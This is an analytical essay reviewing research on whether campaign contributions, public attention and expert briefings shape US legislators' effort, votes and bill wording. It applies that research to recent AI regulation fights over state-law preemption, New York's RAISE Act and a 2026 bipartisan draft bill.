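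Moscardelli, La Raja and Kraft (2008), in *Buying Time in the Connecticut Legislature Before Clean Elections*, repeated the study with labour unions and a state bill against moving jobs abroad. Labor Committee members who received more union money were more active on the bill, and this was broadly true of two other bills that unions cared about. Union money didn't make the unions' opponents less active. But the committee had only 14 members, so two or three unusual people could have produced the result.

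The jobs bill also went to two other committees, one with 55 members, where union money didn't predict members' effort. Moscardelli and colleagues think this is because unions hadn't singled out those committees for extra contributions. But if money alone produced effort, the members of those committees who got the most union money should still have done more than their colleagues. Unions may have asked only Labor Committee members for help, or that committee's strongest union supporters may have attracted the money and done the work because of that support. The bill passed the state House but died in the Senate.

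### Tracing requests into the health bill

A legislator's effort is worth most to a donor if it changes the text of a bill. In *Buying Amendments?*, McKay (2019) looked for such changes in the Senate Finance Committee's 2009 work on the Affordable Care Act. She argued that money should work best when a single legislator can deliver a private benefit to a group without attracting criticism. Floor votes rarely meet these conditions, because one senator seldom decides the result. But a single senator can propose an amendment that adds a few words for one kind of clinic, and hardly anyone will notice.

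McKay compared the requests that 866 groups made in written comments to the committee with 564 amendments that senators offered there, according to the University of Exeter's *New research shows "stunning influence" of health lobbyists over US politicians*. She used plagiarism detection software, among other methods, to find senators who had done what a group asked. She also traced contributions from PACs and individual lobbyists, linked the lobbyists to their clients, and collected information on fundraising events.

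Suppose a group of dialysis clinics asked the committee to cover "treatment that a trained relative provides at home", and a senator's amendment contained the same words. The senator probably took them from the clinics, although both could have copied an older bill.

McKay found that groups' contributions were related to their success in getting what they asked for, whether she compared individual groups, opposing sides, or pairs of one group and one senator. The pairs are the most informative because they link each senator's favours to that senator's own funders. Groups that raised money for a senator were significantly more likely to get a favour from that senator than groups that didn't.

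The relationship was particularly strong for amendments in committee. But most of the amendments with small, innocuous-looking phrases that McKay linked to special interest money never made it into the bill, according to the University of Exeter. Many donors may therefore have got a senator to propose their wording without changing the law.

Contributions also mattered more when legislators had no strong preference. This seems to differ from Hall and Wayman's theory, which is mainly about firm supporters. But most senators have no opinion to change on a clause about one kind of clinic. If a senator proposes the clause to please a donor, it is hard to say whether the donor has bought a position or effort.

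McKay's matches are good evidence of whose words senators used, but weaker evidence of why they used them. A senator with many dialysis patients in her state might propose the clinics' amendment to help those patients, and the clinics might hold a fundraiser for her because she is helpful. In *What do campaign contributions buy?*, McKay also found that health lobbyists were more likely to give to members of the committees drafting the law than to other members, and gave more often during the drafting than at other times. Lobbyists evidently thought this was a good time to give, but the committee members would have been working on health policy whether or not anyone funded them.

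### Concentrated donors and wider agendas

Parmigiani (2025), in *Campaign contributions and legislative behavior*, looked at the work of members of Congress across all subjects. Members who get a larger share of their donations from top donors sponsor fewer bills, speak less on the floor and testify less often before committees. The link with sponsorship is stronger for subjects related to redistribution, such as health and social welfare.

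Parmigiani suggests that these members may be returning favours to their top donors, trying to keep their support, or enjoying more leisure because their funding feels secure. The main finding in the Niskanen Center's *Legislators Are Raising Money Instead of Making Policy*, an interview with Michael Kistner, is that legislators who spend a lot of time raising money spend less time making policy. If a few generous donors save a member some fundraising, she should have more time for bills, which makes Parmigiani's result more surprising. But causation could also run the other way, because active members get more attention and may attract a wider range of donors.

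*Access Scarcity, Legislative Generalization, and the Business-Oriented Shift of the Congressional Agenda* describes members introducing bills in more policy areas as business money rewards it. The average House member introduced bills in 5.5 policy areas in the late 1980s and 7.2 by 2019-2020, with most of the growth in business areas such as energy, transport and health. Business areas' share of all bills rose from 49.7% in 1989-1990 to 57.7% in 2019-2020, with similar growth in both parties.

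The proposed explanation is that lobbyists now want more time than the members who know their industry best can give. A company that can't get an expert's attention may settle for a less specialised member, who can attract its money by introducing a bill in its field. The study compared each House member's record at different times between 1990 and 2020. Introducing bills in one more business area was associated with about $12,300 more from business PACs, less than 3% of what the average member raised from them. Introducing bills in more non-business areas made no detectable difference.

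A company that settles for a less powerful ally may not get much. The Independent Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out in a review of McKay's later book that the members most willing to be lobbied tend to have the least influence over policy.

Parmigiani's finding doesn't contradict the one about business agendas, because they measure different things. Parmigiani looked at how much members do in total and how concentrated the donations they receive are, whereas the other study counted subjects and added up business PAC money. The two findings may even fit together. A member who wants another $100,000 from PACs needs at least ten of them, because each can give at most $10,000. The donations she receives will probably become less concentrated, and she will have more industries to please. But the link between introducing bills in more business areas and having more varied donors was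 weak.

### Do donors find hard workers or create them?

Groups may simply fund the legislators who already work hardest on their issues. *Show Horses Get the Votes, But Work Horses Get the Money* (Crawford, 2023) describes a study of congressional hearings, which found that members who grandstanded gained votes but no extra PAC money. Contributions also follow positions that come with more work. Brett Guthrie became chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee in January 2025. He raised $1.6 million from PACs in the first nine months of 2025, up from $651,800 in the same period of 2023 (Salant, 2025, *PAC donations flow to new committee chairs, especially US Rep. Brett Guthrie*). A chair has to work on the committee's bills regardless of what he receives, so his contributions and his effort would rise together even if neither affected the other.

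But some legislators may work hard on an industry's problems because they hope it will fund them. Enns, Kelly and colleagues (2016), in *The Power of Economic Interests and the Congressional Economic Policy Agenda*, argue that to get money from organised interests, members have to discuss the economic problems those interests care about. As with votes, comparing members' bills with the contributions they later receive can't show whether members did the work in the hope of money or donors were just thanking them for it.

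The study of business agendas has this problem and, by its own account, has no direct evidence that business money changes what members work on. One of its examples is Earl Blumenauer, an Oregon Democrat who introduced bills in five business areas in 2007-2008, four of them new to him, and raised $302,158 more from business PACs than before. But Democrats had just won control of the House, which would have made him more useful to businesses even if he had introduced the same bills as before.

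Hall and Wayman tried to deal with selection by testing predicted contributions instead of actual ones, as Ansolabehere and colleagues later did. Moscardelli and colleagues used the same method and based their predictions partly on the AFL-CIO's rating of each legislator. A legislator whom unions rate highly will probably work harder on a union bill even if unions give her nothing, so the method can't separate the effect of money from that of her sympathy for unions.

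Studying what happens after donors die deals with selection better. A donor might choose a member because she already works hard on his issues, but the timing of his death is unrelated to her effort. Battaglini, Leone Sciabolazza and colleagues (2024), in *Unobserved Contributions and Political Influence*, identified the 1,000 biggest individual donors in each election cycle and followed the House candidates they had supported from 2008 to 2018, a period in which 278 of these donors died. Candidates who were about to lose a donor were similar to those who weren't.

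After losing a top donor, re-elected members voted more closely with their party and introduced bills on a narrower range of subjects. Both changes were small. On average, the narrowing was about the same as a member going from four bills on each of five subjects to a split of five, five, four, three and three.

Battaglini and colleagues also looked at whether members worked on subjects related to the donor's business. About half had sponsored a bill on such a subject in the last cycle before the donor died, and 75% of those members sponsored none in the next cycle. Some of them would probably have changed subjects even if no donor had died. If half of all members sponsored a relevant bill in any given cycle, regardless of what they had done before, half of those who sponsored one would sponsor none in the next. The 75% figure is well above that, but it would be more convincing alongside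 a figure for similar members whose donors survived. Bills are also sorted into only 20 broad policy areas, so any health bill would count as relevant to a donor who owned a chain of clinics.

This is the best evidence that donors influence what members work on, because selection can't easily explain it. It is less useful for judging influence over bills' wording, since the range of subjects a member covers doesn't show who spoke at a mark-up or whose phrase went into an amendment. McKay's study is more informative about wording, though it deals less well with selection.

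The donors' own contributions don't seem to explain why members changed their behaviour. In the cycle when a donor died, the average candidate received only about $380 less from that donor than in the previous cycle. Top donors can also encourage other people to give, support outside groups that buy advertising, and introduce a member to useful contacts. Battaglini and colleagues think the loss of this wider support explains the change. A group that sends a PAC cheque but can't offer those connections should therefore expect less influence over a member's work.

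## Does money count for more on technical issues that few voters follow?

Some of the strongest signs that money influences legislators come from issues that hardly anyone outside the affected industry follows, such as the sugar programme and the one-phrase health amendments that McKay traced to interest groups. Either the lack of public attention or the technical complexity could explain this. Sugar import quotas are easy to understand, which suggests that a lack of public attention can be enough on its own.

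In 1986, the political scientist William Gormley proposed a grid that sorts regulatory issues by salience and complexity. The table gives an example for each of the grid's four boxes.

| | Easy to understand | Hard to understand |
|---|---|---|
| **Many voters follow it** | Whether to allow a data centre in town | The 2008 bank rescue |
| **Few voters follow it** | Sugar import quotas | Rules on company takeovers |

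Gormley expected politicians, journalists and citizens' groups to dominate issues like the one in the top left box. He expected business and specialists to settle issues like the one in the bottom right box among themselves, which he called "board room" politics.

Technical issues also tend to be obscure, because journalists struggle to explain a complicated clause and readers skip the article. A researcher who finds that donors do better on obscure technical bills than on famous simple ones therefore can't tell whether the obscurity or the complexity helped the donors.

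### What attention does to a legislator's price

*Legislators and Interest Groups* (Denzau and Munger, 1986) works out what a legislator who wants to be re-elected should charge for a policy. A favour for a donor brings in campaign money that she can use to win votes, but it may lose her the votes of people who dislike the policy.

Suppose $1,000 of advertising wins a member of Congress ten votes. If backing a clause would lose her 2,000 votes at home, she needs $200,000 to win them back, or the maximum gift from 20 PACs. If it would lose her only 20 votes, she needs $2,000, which is close to the average PAC gift in 2000.

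The price of a legislator's help also depends on how easily she can deliver it. A capable member of the right committee might get the clause into a bill in an afternoon, while someone on another committee could work on it for a month and fail. Denzau and Munger predict that interest groups will seek out legislators whose voters are indifferent to what the group wants. They draw the fairly comforting conclusion that voters who care about a policy are represented even if they have no organisation, because a group would have to pay their legislator more to act against their wishes.

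Voters' opposition makes a legislator's support more expensive to win only if they find out what she is doing, or she fears that they will. A district may be quiet about a clause because nobody there minds it or because nobody there has heard of it, and in either case contributors can win her support for little money. This leaves even voters who would be furious about the clause if they understood it unprotected.

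Culpepper (2010), in *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, studied Europe and Japan and reached a similar conclusion about public attention, that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". He looked at the rules on hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. Takeovers can lead to reorganisations and layoffs, so the rules have large consequences, but the public rarely follows them. Political parties and legislatures mostly stay out of the issue, which leaves organised managers to make the rules.

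According to the abstract of Culpepper's *Quiet politics and business power* (2011), managers owed their influence to their lobbying capacity and legislators' deference to them, not to campaign donations. The book is therefore easy to mistake for evidence that contributions matter most on quiet issues. Donations might matter more in Congress, because American campaigns depend much more on private money than most European ones do. But Culpepper's cases show that business can dominate a quiet issue without relying on campaign donations.

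In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, Culpepper (2021) wrote that this kind of influence depends on politicians' respect for expertise, and that business loses a valuable resource when populist politicians reject experts. Danish unions have used the same methods and also benefited when issues got little public attention. Groups with less money can win when they get the media to cover an issue, although coverage doesn't always hurt business. Swiss companies lost popular votes on immigration and executive pay, but they helped defeat an inheritance tax by presenting it as a threat to small and medium-sized firms.

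### Voting while the news is about something else

The best test of whether attention matters uses natural disasters, which push politics out of the news at times unrelated to what Congress is voting on. *Natural Disasters, Moral Hazard, and Special Interests in Congress* (Kaplan, Spenkuch and Yuan, 2018) compares House votes held shortly before and after 200 sudden disasters in the United States, such as earthquakes and hurricanes. It covers all 1,525 bills from 2005 to 2017 that reached a recorded vote on final passage and on which at least one interest group had taken a public position.

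For each vote, Kaplan and colleagues checked whether a member had sided with the groups that had given her campaign the most money. For example, Patrick McHenry, a North Carolina Republican, had received $254,050 from groups that supported a bill to weaken consumer protections in car lending, and $1,000 from groups that opposed it. He voted for the bill, so they counted him as voting with his donors.

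Members sided with their donors about 80% of the time in the three days before a disaster and about 86% of the time in the three days from its onset, according to the American Economic Association's *Under the cover of disaster* (2025), a summary of the published study. The rate then returned to normal. In the 2018 version of the study, the link between contribution size and votes was nearly three times as strong as usual on the day of the disaster and more than twice as strong the day after.

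A shift of six percentage points could change a close result. For example, a bill might normally fail by 205 votes to 225, with the main donors of 300 members supporting it and the main donors of another 100 opposing it. If 6% of each group switched their votes to match their donors' positions, the bill would gain 18 votes and lose six, passing by 217 to 213.

Disasters might affect votes for reasons other than distraction, and Kaplan and colleagues tested several of them:

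- Members might have been reacting to the damage, but those from states that the disaster hadn't touched also moved towards their donors.
- Leaders might have added popular relief money to bills. That should have made everyone more likely to vote Yes, whereas members whose donors opposed a bill became more likely to vote No.
- Leaders might have saved controversial bills for a day when nobody was watching. But the House didn't hold more passage votes after disasters, and the bills it voted on hadn't attracted more interest groups or more money.

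Distraction is therefore the most likely explanation. The published version, *Pandering in the Shadows* (2025), also found that media coverage of individual legislators, the kind a member would worry about most, fell after a disaster.

Patrick Balles, Ulrich Matter and Alois Stutzer tested the same idea in a study published in 2024. Kaplan and colleagues say an early version used nearly the same data and reached virtually the same result. Their study also included man-made events such as terrorist attacks and mass shootings. This adds cases, but a shooting might change what gun groups want from Congress as well as what the news covers. The agreement between the two studies shows that the finding doesn't depend on one team's choices, but it adds little other evidence because both teams studied largely the same votes.

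The size of the effect is a bit surprising, because the main evening news programmes cut their political coverage by only about 0.6 minutes on the day of a disaster, from the usual nine or so. Kaplan and colleagues treat television as a rough measure of general attention, which may fall by much more. It's also odd that members respond so strongly to a distraction of a few days, when an opponent can look up their votes a year later. Members may care more about immediate news coverage than about a possible attack advertisement later.

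As Kaplan and colleagues say, their study doesn't show that contributions changed anyone's vote. Members who think nobody is watching might do what their donors want, or they might follow their own preferences, which often match their donors'. In both cases voters lose influence when they aren't paying attention, but removing the money would help only in the first.

Final passage votes are among the most visible things a legislator does. If a few days of distraction can change even these votes, interest groups could have much more influence over decisions that never make the news. Kaplan and colleagues couldn't check this because interest groups rarely take public positions on individual amendments.

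### When legislators can't easily judge a bill

There is much less evidence on whether an issue's complexity changes how much contributions matter. Complexity could make them matter less, because money doesn't help a legislator understand a formula, or more, if a contribution gets the donor's lobbyist a meeting to explain it.

Esterling (2007), in *Buying Expertise*, studied committee hearings on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, and found that members with more ability to analyse policy tended to attract more contributions. If donors wanted to exploit legislators' ignorance, we would expect the reverse. These members also did more of the analytical work in hearings and spent less effort on the symbolic aspects of policy that interest constituents. Esterling argues that contributions therefore give members a long-term reason to become better at policy.

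This makes sense if donors want clauses that work, since a member who understands payment rules can write a better amendment. But the finding doesn't show whose interests the able members served, and a health company would presumably fund an expert who agreed with it. Able members may also rise to positions that attract money anyway.

Housing finance, a technical subject, offers many more votes to study. *The Political Economy of the Subprime Mortgage Credit Expansion* (Mian, Sufi and Trebbi, 2013) examines more than 700 House roll calls from the years before and during the 2008 financial crisis. For each one, it tests whether contributions from mortgage lenders and brokers predicted how members voted, after accounting for members' ideology, their districts' income, education and racial make-up, and contributions from other financial companies.

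Mortgage industry contributions predicted 3% of votes in 1995-1996 and around 20% by 2003-2004, when lending to people with poor credit was booming. If contributions and votes were unrelated, we would expect about 5% by chance. Contributions from the rest of the financial industry showed no similar trend. The average member received only about $3,300 from the mortgage industry per two-year Congress.

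However, voters' interests became a better predictor too. The share of a district's people who had poor credit predicted 30% of the votes in 1997-1998 and about 70% in 2003-2004. Many of these people wanted mortgages, and the industry increasingly funded the members who represented them. A member who voted for easier lending might have been helping her donors, her constituents or both. Mian and colleagues call their evidence "suggestive" and blame pressure from borrowers as well as lenders. They didn't sort the votes by complexity, so they can't show that money mattered more on bills that were harder to understand.

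One of the bills in the study, the Responsible Lending Act of 2005, would have replaced state laws against abusive mortgage lending with a weaker federal standard. Members of Congress who received more contributions from the mortgage industry were more likely to co-sponsor it, but doubling the contributions was associated with an increase of less than one percentage point in the likelihood of co-sponsorship. The bill never passed, partly because one of its two main sponsors, Robert Ney, became caught up in a corruption scandal. Contributions had no clear relationship with who co-sponsored a rival bill modelled on North Carolina's tougher rules.

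A House vote in May 2007 shows that legislators can make a serious technical mistake without much influence from donors. By 383 votes to 36, the House approved an amendment limiting how a new regulator would judge the investments of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant government-backed mortgage companies. The regulator could consider only risks to the companies themselves, not risks to the whole financial system. Sixteen months later, the government had to take over both companies. Members from districts with more poor-credit borrowers were more likely to vote for the amendment, but contributions do not easily explain such a large majority in both parties. Many members may not have seen why the wording mattered.

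The bank rescue of October 2008 suggests that contributions can matter even when voters are paying attention. It allowed the Treasury to spend up to $700 billion on banks and their bad assets, and the vote on it was one of the most closely watched in years. Mian, Sufi and Trebbi (2008), in *The Political Economy of the U.S. Mortgage Default Crisis*, found that House members who had received more from the financial industry were still more likely to support it. An increase of one standard deviation in these contributions, a typical gap between members, was associated with a chance of voting Yes that was 10 percentage points higher. The House had rejected the rescue four days before passing it, and among members who voted No the first time, those with more financial industry contributions were more likely to switch.

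Contributions were still relevant despite the attention this bill received, perhaps because it was also very hard to judge. Members had days to decide whether banks would collapse without it, and those with more friends in finance may have heard more predictions of collapse. But the industry could also have spent years funding members who already trusted banks. The study used each member's average contributions per term since 1993, so most of the money had arrived long before anyone proposed a rescue.

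Mian and colleagues also looked at a bill from that July to help homeowners refinance their mortgages and avoid losing their homes. Almost every Democrat supported it, so the researchers concentrated on Republicans. They found that contributions from the financial industry made no detectable difference to how Republicans voted, but mortgage defaults did. A Republican whose district had a default rate one standard deviation above average was about 13 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill, and defaults mattered about twice as much in very close districts. These members responded to voters who had an obvious stake in the bill, especially when their own seats were at risk.

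### Why the bigger spender often loses

Few voters follow most issues in Washington, so if money decided such issues, the side with more of it should usually win. Frank Baumgartner and his co-authors followed 98 issues that lobbyists were working on and found only a weak relationship between each side's resources and the outcome. Defenders of the status quo usually won, regardless of how much each side spent.

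The status quo has an advantage because opponents can kill a bill by stopping it at any one stage. If a bill has to clear six stages and has a 70% chance at each, it has about a 12% chance of passing. A group that spends heavily to raise the chance at every stage to 80% will still lose about three times out of four.

Resources may still affect results even when the relationship between the two is weak. Companies may spend most when they expect a hard fight, and an industry that fails to block a law can still win an exemption from it.

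Another large study fits the salience argument better. Mark Smith looked at well over 2,000 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, one of the biggest spenders on lobbying, had taken a position. According to an essay in American Affairs, the Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. The essay argues that the issues all businesses can agree on are often ones voters care about, which gives politicians a reason to resist. A single industry that wants one sentence changed rarely meets that resistance.

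The status quo also favors different sides on different issues. AI safety advocates who want a new federal law have to win at every stage, so AI companies that oppose it can concentrate on the stage where it is easiest to block. But when companies want Congress to override state AI laws, they are the ones seeking a change, and their opponents have the advantage. That advantage is weaker when the clause is part of a bill that leaders are determined to pass, because opponents then have to get the clause removed or defeat the whole bill.

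### How visible AI policy has become

AI is no longer an obscure subject. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that by September 2026, members of Congress were expressing more willingness to regulate AI development. In November, voters sided against data centres in 40 of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted.

But the campaigns against data centres were largely about electricity bills, water and pollution. A voter who doesn't want a data centre near her house may have no opinion about who should audit an AI model, and may not even know that anyone has proposed audits. So AI bills don't fit in a single box of Gormley's grid. Voters may know a bill's main idea but not the clauses that determine its effect, though a campaign about a clause can make it more visible in a few weeks.

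The 2025 attempt to ban state AI laws shows how quickly that can happen. In May, House Republicans included a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws in a tax and spending bill of more than 1,000 pages. The House passed the bill by one vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for it, later said she hadn't known the ban was there. By the time the Senate took up the bill, state attorneys general, governors and child-safety groups were campaigning against the ban, which was easy to explain to voters as Congress stopping their state from regulating AI.

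Senators settled the text in negotiations shortly before the vote. Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter in the Senate, tied it to federal broadband money, then agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican critic, on a five-year version with exemptions. Blackburn soon abandoned the deal, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

Large technology companies had lobbied for the ban, so its removal was a clear defeat for a well-funded side on an issue that had become visible. The margin makes the ban look less popular with senators than it was, because Cruz himself voted to remove it once the deal had collapsed. The vote also can't be used to measure the effect of contributions, since senators who had received a lot of technology money voted the same way as those who had received none.

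The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act, a safety law for developers of the most powerful AI models, in June 2025, but the important changes came after the recorded votes. The state's governor can negotiate changes with legislative leaders before signing a bill, and the legislature passes those changes the following year. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes this way before signing the RAISE Act in December.

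The agreed changes cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. They also removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm. But developers still had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and the state got a new office to oversee them. The public could easily follow whether Hochul signed the bill, but noticing that the version she signed differed from the one the legislature had passed would have taken much more effort.

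AI companies and their trade groups lobbied against the original version. About a month before the signing, a super PAC funded by AI investors said it would campaign against the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores. Neither fact shows that money caused any particular change. Hochul might have wanted rules closer to those California had already adopted, which many companies also preferred. A study of roll-call votes would not help determine whether money mattered, because legislators had voted on the tougher text.

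Six House members from both parties, led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, published the 269-page draft AI bill in June 2026 and asked for comments before formally introducing it, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). For three years, the draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though states could still regulate how people use or deploy them. In exchange, the federal government would set safety standards for transparency, audits and whistleblower protection, which state attorneys general could enforce.

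Most of the public argument was about preemption. The week the draft came out, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger AI rules, started running ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan "to oppose a ban on state AI legislation". The group's president, Brad Carson, a former congressman, called preemption a "generational mistake". The Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but also opposed preemption.

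Even this well-known part of the draft depends on wording that few voters would read. Suppose a state law requires companies to test a model for dangerous abilities before offering it to residents. A company could argue that the law regulates development, because the testing happens before release, while the state could argue that it regulates only deployment. If courts agreed with the company, the draft would override many more state laws than a reader might expect. Trahan's office said that existing safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but Roll Call noted that the text doesn't distinguish this from preemption.

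Other important choices attracted less public argument. The draft's safety requirements apply to large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A new company with a very powerful model and billions of dollars from investors would be exempt if it hadn't sold much yet. Companies that break the rules would owe up to $1 million a day. A year of maximum fines would take 73% of revenue for a company just above the threshold, but less than 1% for one with revenue of $50 billion.

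These details are typical of the bottom right of the grid, where a well-informed lobbyist could gain a lot by changing a few words. A lobbyist would seek such changes from the sponsors' offices, which had written the text and were inviting suggestions before any committee had voted on it. No public evidence connects a contribution to a particular clause. The documented spending aimed directly at the draft was the advertising campaign in Massachusetts, which was meant to make preemption politically riskier for Trahan by telling her voters about it. This approach would be much harder for a group that wanted to change the revenue threshold, because the group would first have to explain to voters what the threshold does.

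## Does giving legislators expertise change what they do?

A group that wanted to change the revenue threshold in the Obernolte-Trahan draft might be able to do so without involving voters, by sending a few congressional aides replacement text and a list of the developers that the current wording exempts. Researchers have run more randomised experiments on this kind of help than on contributions, because giving out information at random is cheap and legal.

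### Helping a legislator do what she already wants

Lobbyists spend most of their time on legislators who already agree with them. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, Hall and Deardorff (2006) argued that this is because lobbyists usually aren't trying to change legislators' minds. In their theory, lobbyists mostly give sympathetic legislators free information and labour so that those legislators can do more towards a shared aim.

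In Hall and Deardorff's model, a legislator divides a fixed amount of effort, including her staff's time, among the issues she cares about. Lobbyists can't easily change how much she cares about each issue, but they can add to the effort she has available.

Suppose a legislator's office has 100 hours a month for policy work and spends 25 of them on AI safety. A lobbyist then does 25 hours of AI safety work that the office would have done anyway, such as writing a speech. Hall and Deardorff call this a simple grant. The office now has 25 hours to spare, and if its priorities stay the same, it will spend only about six of them on AI safety. The issue gets about 31 hours of work instead of 25, and the lobbyist's other 19 hours have in effect gone to farming, veterans and the legislator's other priorities.

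A matching grant does more for the lobbyist's issue. If the lobbyist offers an hour of help for every hour the office spends on AI safety, the office's usual 25 hours produce 50 hours of work. The office may also move hours from other issues, because an hour spent on AI safety now achieves twice as much. Hall and Deardorff think most lobbying resembles a matching grant, since the legislator has to offer amendments and call in favours from colleagues herself, and an aide who helps her has to drop something else.

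The theory predicts that lobbyists will concentrate on their strongest allies. An office that already spends 75 of its 100 hours on AI safety would put about 19 of 25 free hours into it, compared with six in the first office. The theory also predicts that lobbyists will favour committee chairs and party leaders, who can achieve more with each hour. Opponents have no use for help towards a goal they reject, and undecided legislators might waste it.

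This would explain why congressional offices often invite think tanks to testify, and even ask them for help, although few think tanks have a PAC. It also avoids a problem with theories of vote buying, which have to explain why either side would keep an illegal bargain. A lobbyist and a legislator who want the same thing don't need a bargain, and the lobbyist has no reason to mislead the legislator. Ellis and Groll, in *Strategic Legislative Subsidies*, add that policymakers can also act strategically to get this help.

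Some of the help lobbyists give their allies in the legislature is political. A lobbyist may tell an ally which members are wavering and what worries them, and the ally can use this to win them over. A researcher who compared members' votes with how often lobbyists contacted them would miss this effect, because the lobbyist never spoke to the members who switched.

Hall and Deardorff accept that lobbyists sometimes try to change a legislator's mind directly. They expect this only when she has weak views, a public vote is coming and the result is in doubt, a combination they consider uncommon. The theory therefore offers little hope to a group that most of a committee opposes. Hall and Wayman had earlier argued that PAC money buys effort, but Hall and Deardorff suspected that contributions would have little direct effect on effort once researchers accounted for lobbying.

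The theory fits what researchers already knew about whom lobbyists talk to, but Hall and Deardorff designed it to fit those findings. A better test is whether legislators who receive expert help behave differently.

### How short of expertise is Congress?

Free help is most useful to an office that can't produce its own. In 2009, the average House member employed 16 people and the average senator 43, and they also had to answer letters, handle constituents' problems and manage the schedule. Committees employ more specialists, but after Republicans won control of the House, they cut its committee staff from more than 2,000 in 1993 to about 1,300 in 1995. The committees had not regained those posts 20 years later. Business lobbying grew a great deal over the same period.

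Also in 1995, Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on science and technology since the 1970s. The office had about 140 permanent staff, cost a little over $20 million a year and had published around 750 studies. Critics thought it was slow, since a full study could take two years, and some Republicans thought it was biased. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could restore the office just by funding it again.

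Congress has since rebuilt some of this capacity. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, set up a science and technology team in 2019 that grew to more than 100 people. On AI, Senate leaders held nine closed "insight forums" in 2023 with company executives, researchers and campaigners. A House task force of 24 members published a long report on AI in December 2024. The forums and the task force informed many members, but both were temporary.

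Losing a source of expertise on a subject may make legislators less likely to support bills on it. Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, studied an unnamed state legislature that had abolished its joint committee on veterans' affairs. The median House member cosponsored (publicly signed on to support) 12.5% of veterans' bills in the last session with the committee and 4.7% in the next. In the Senate, the figure fell from 15.9% to 10.5%. Members who had never sat on the committee also cosponsored fewer veterans' bills, and there was no similar fall for bills on other subjects.

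Besides informing people, though, the committee held hearings, worked with veterans' groups and, according to the state's veterans department, won support for bills. So legislators may have missed its encouragement as much as its knowledge.

### Briefings by staff and by lobbyists

Zelizer's experiment in the same legislature isolates the effect of information better. An aide to the bipartisan Veterans Caucus met one-to-one with 76 House members. The four bills the aide would explain to each member were chosen at random from 16 veterans' bills. For each bill, a one-page report set out the current law, the problem, the proposed change and the cost. One bill would have stopped military training courses from using up students' eligibility for a state scholarship, at a cost of more than $200,000 a year. The aide told members that the caucus hadn't endorsed any of the bills.

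Members cosponsored 13.5% of the bills the aide had explained to them and 8.1% of the others. That is about 16 extra cosponsorships from 304 explanations, or roughly one for every five meetings. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. It was about the same for bills that reached the House floor. Every member must have heard of those bills, so the aide was probably doing more than telling members that the bills existed.

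One bill contained a serious drafting error, and the aide's briefing on it was critical. Members who received the briefing were 16 percentage points less likely than other members to cosponsor the bill and 17 points less likely to vote for it, even though the sponsor had corrected the error before the vote. This may be a sign that legislators care whether a bill works, but only about 19 members would have had the briefing, and Zelizer singled out the bill after seeing the results.

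The briefings seemed to work mainly on members who were already inclined to support a bill, which Zelizer measured by how often they had cosponsored the same sponsor's other bills. Members with an average record of agreement cosponsored 10.7% of the bills explained to them and 5.1% of the rest, while those who rarely agreed with the sponsor hardly responded. This fits Hall and Deardorff's theory, but it's less certain than the main result. When Zelizer measured agreement using only the previous session, which the briefings couldn't have affected, the pattern was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance.

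The setting was also unusually favourable. The state had 579 registered lobbyists, and none represented veterans. Members had few staff, and hardly anyone opposes veterans. In Congress, a one-page report on an AI bill would compete with many other reports, some contradicting it.

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) used four experiments to test whether lobbyists could do what the aide had done. The first, run the following year, randomly assigned House members to hear about veterans' bills from the same aide, from an outside advocate or from neither. The advocate was a disabled veteran who had once interned in the legislature and knew it well.

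The other three experiments took place in a northern state whose legislators work all year and have far more staff. A private college's lobbyist emailed legislators a page of research on two items in the state budget and asked them to tweet their support. The lobbyist repeated this the next year and also sent the page by post. In the fourth experiment, the president of an association of colleges emailed legislators about student aid. The table shows how many legislators publicly supported each bill or budget item, and the difference between the groups after adjusting for which bills each group happened to get.

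| Who supplied the information | Support without it | Support with it | Adjusted difference (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caucus aide, first year | 8.1% | 13.5% | +5.0 points (1.7) |
| Caucus aide, second year | 16.3% | 26.7% | +4.0 points (3.1) |
| Outside advocate | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 points (2.1) |
| College lobbyist, first year | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 points (1.4) |
| College lobbyist, second year | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 points (1.7) |
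| College association president | 0% | 0% | 0 |

None of the lobbyists had a detectable effect. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators are more cautious about information from lobbyists than from their own staff, but the comparison supports this less firmly than the percentages suggest. The aide's raw advantage of ten points in the second year shrinks to four after adjustment, because two popular bills were overrepresented in the aide's group. Those four points could be due to chance. So could the gap between the aide and the advocate, which is about five points with a standard error of nearly four.

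Still, the aide's two results agree. Averaging them, with more weight on the more precise one, gives an effect of 4.8 points with a standard error of about 1.5. The aide's briefings therefore probably worked, but it is less clear that the advocate's would have been worse if repeated. In a later article, Zelizer found that the effects of briefings also spread to colleagues who take cues from one another. If some members of the comparison group learned about the bills this way, the figures in the table understate a briefing's effect.

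The results for the college lobbyists are more precise, ruling out an increase of more than two or three points, but they are less relevant because few legislators would tweet about a budget item in any circumstances. *Writing Your Representatives*, an essay for people considering political advocacy, points out that each legislator heard from the lobbyist only once or twice, whereas lobbyists usually say their influence comes from long relationships.

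These experiments also tested a kind of lobbying that the subsidy theory doesn't predict. The legislators were chosen at random, so many weren't allies, and the researchers measured public support instead of effort. The bills were also already written, and Camp and colleagues accept that lobbyists may matter more in setting the agenda, drafting a bill or amending it in committee. A better test of the theory would offer draft amendments to a random half of a group's allies on a committee and count how many they proposed and how many survived.

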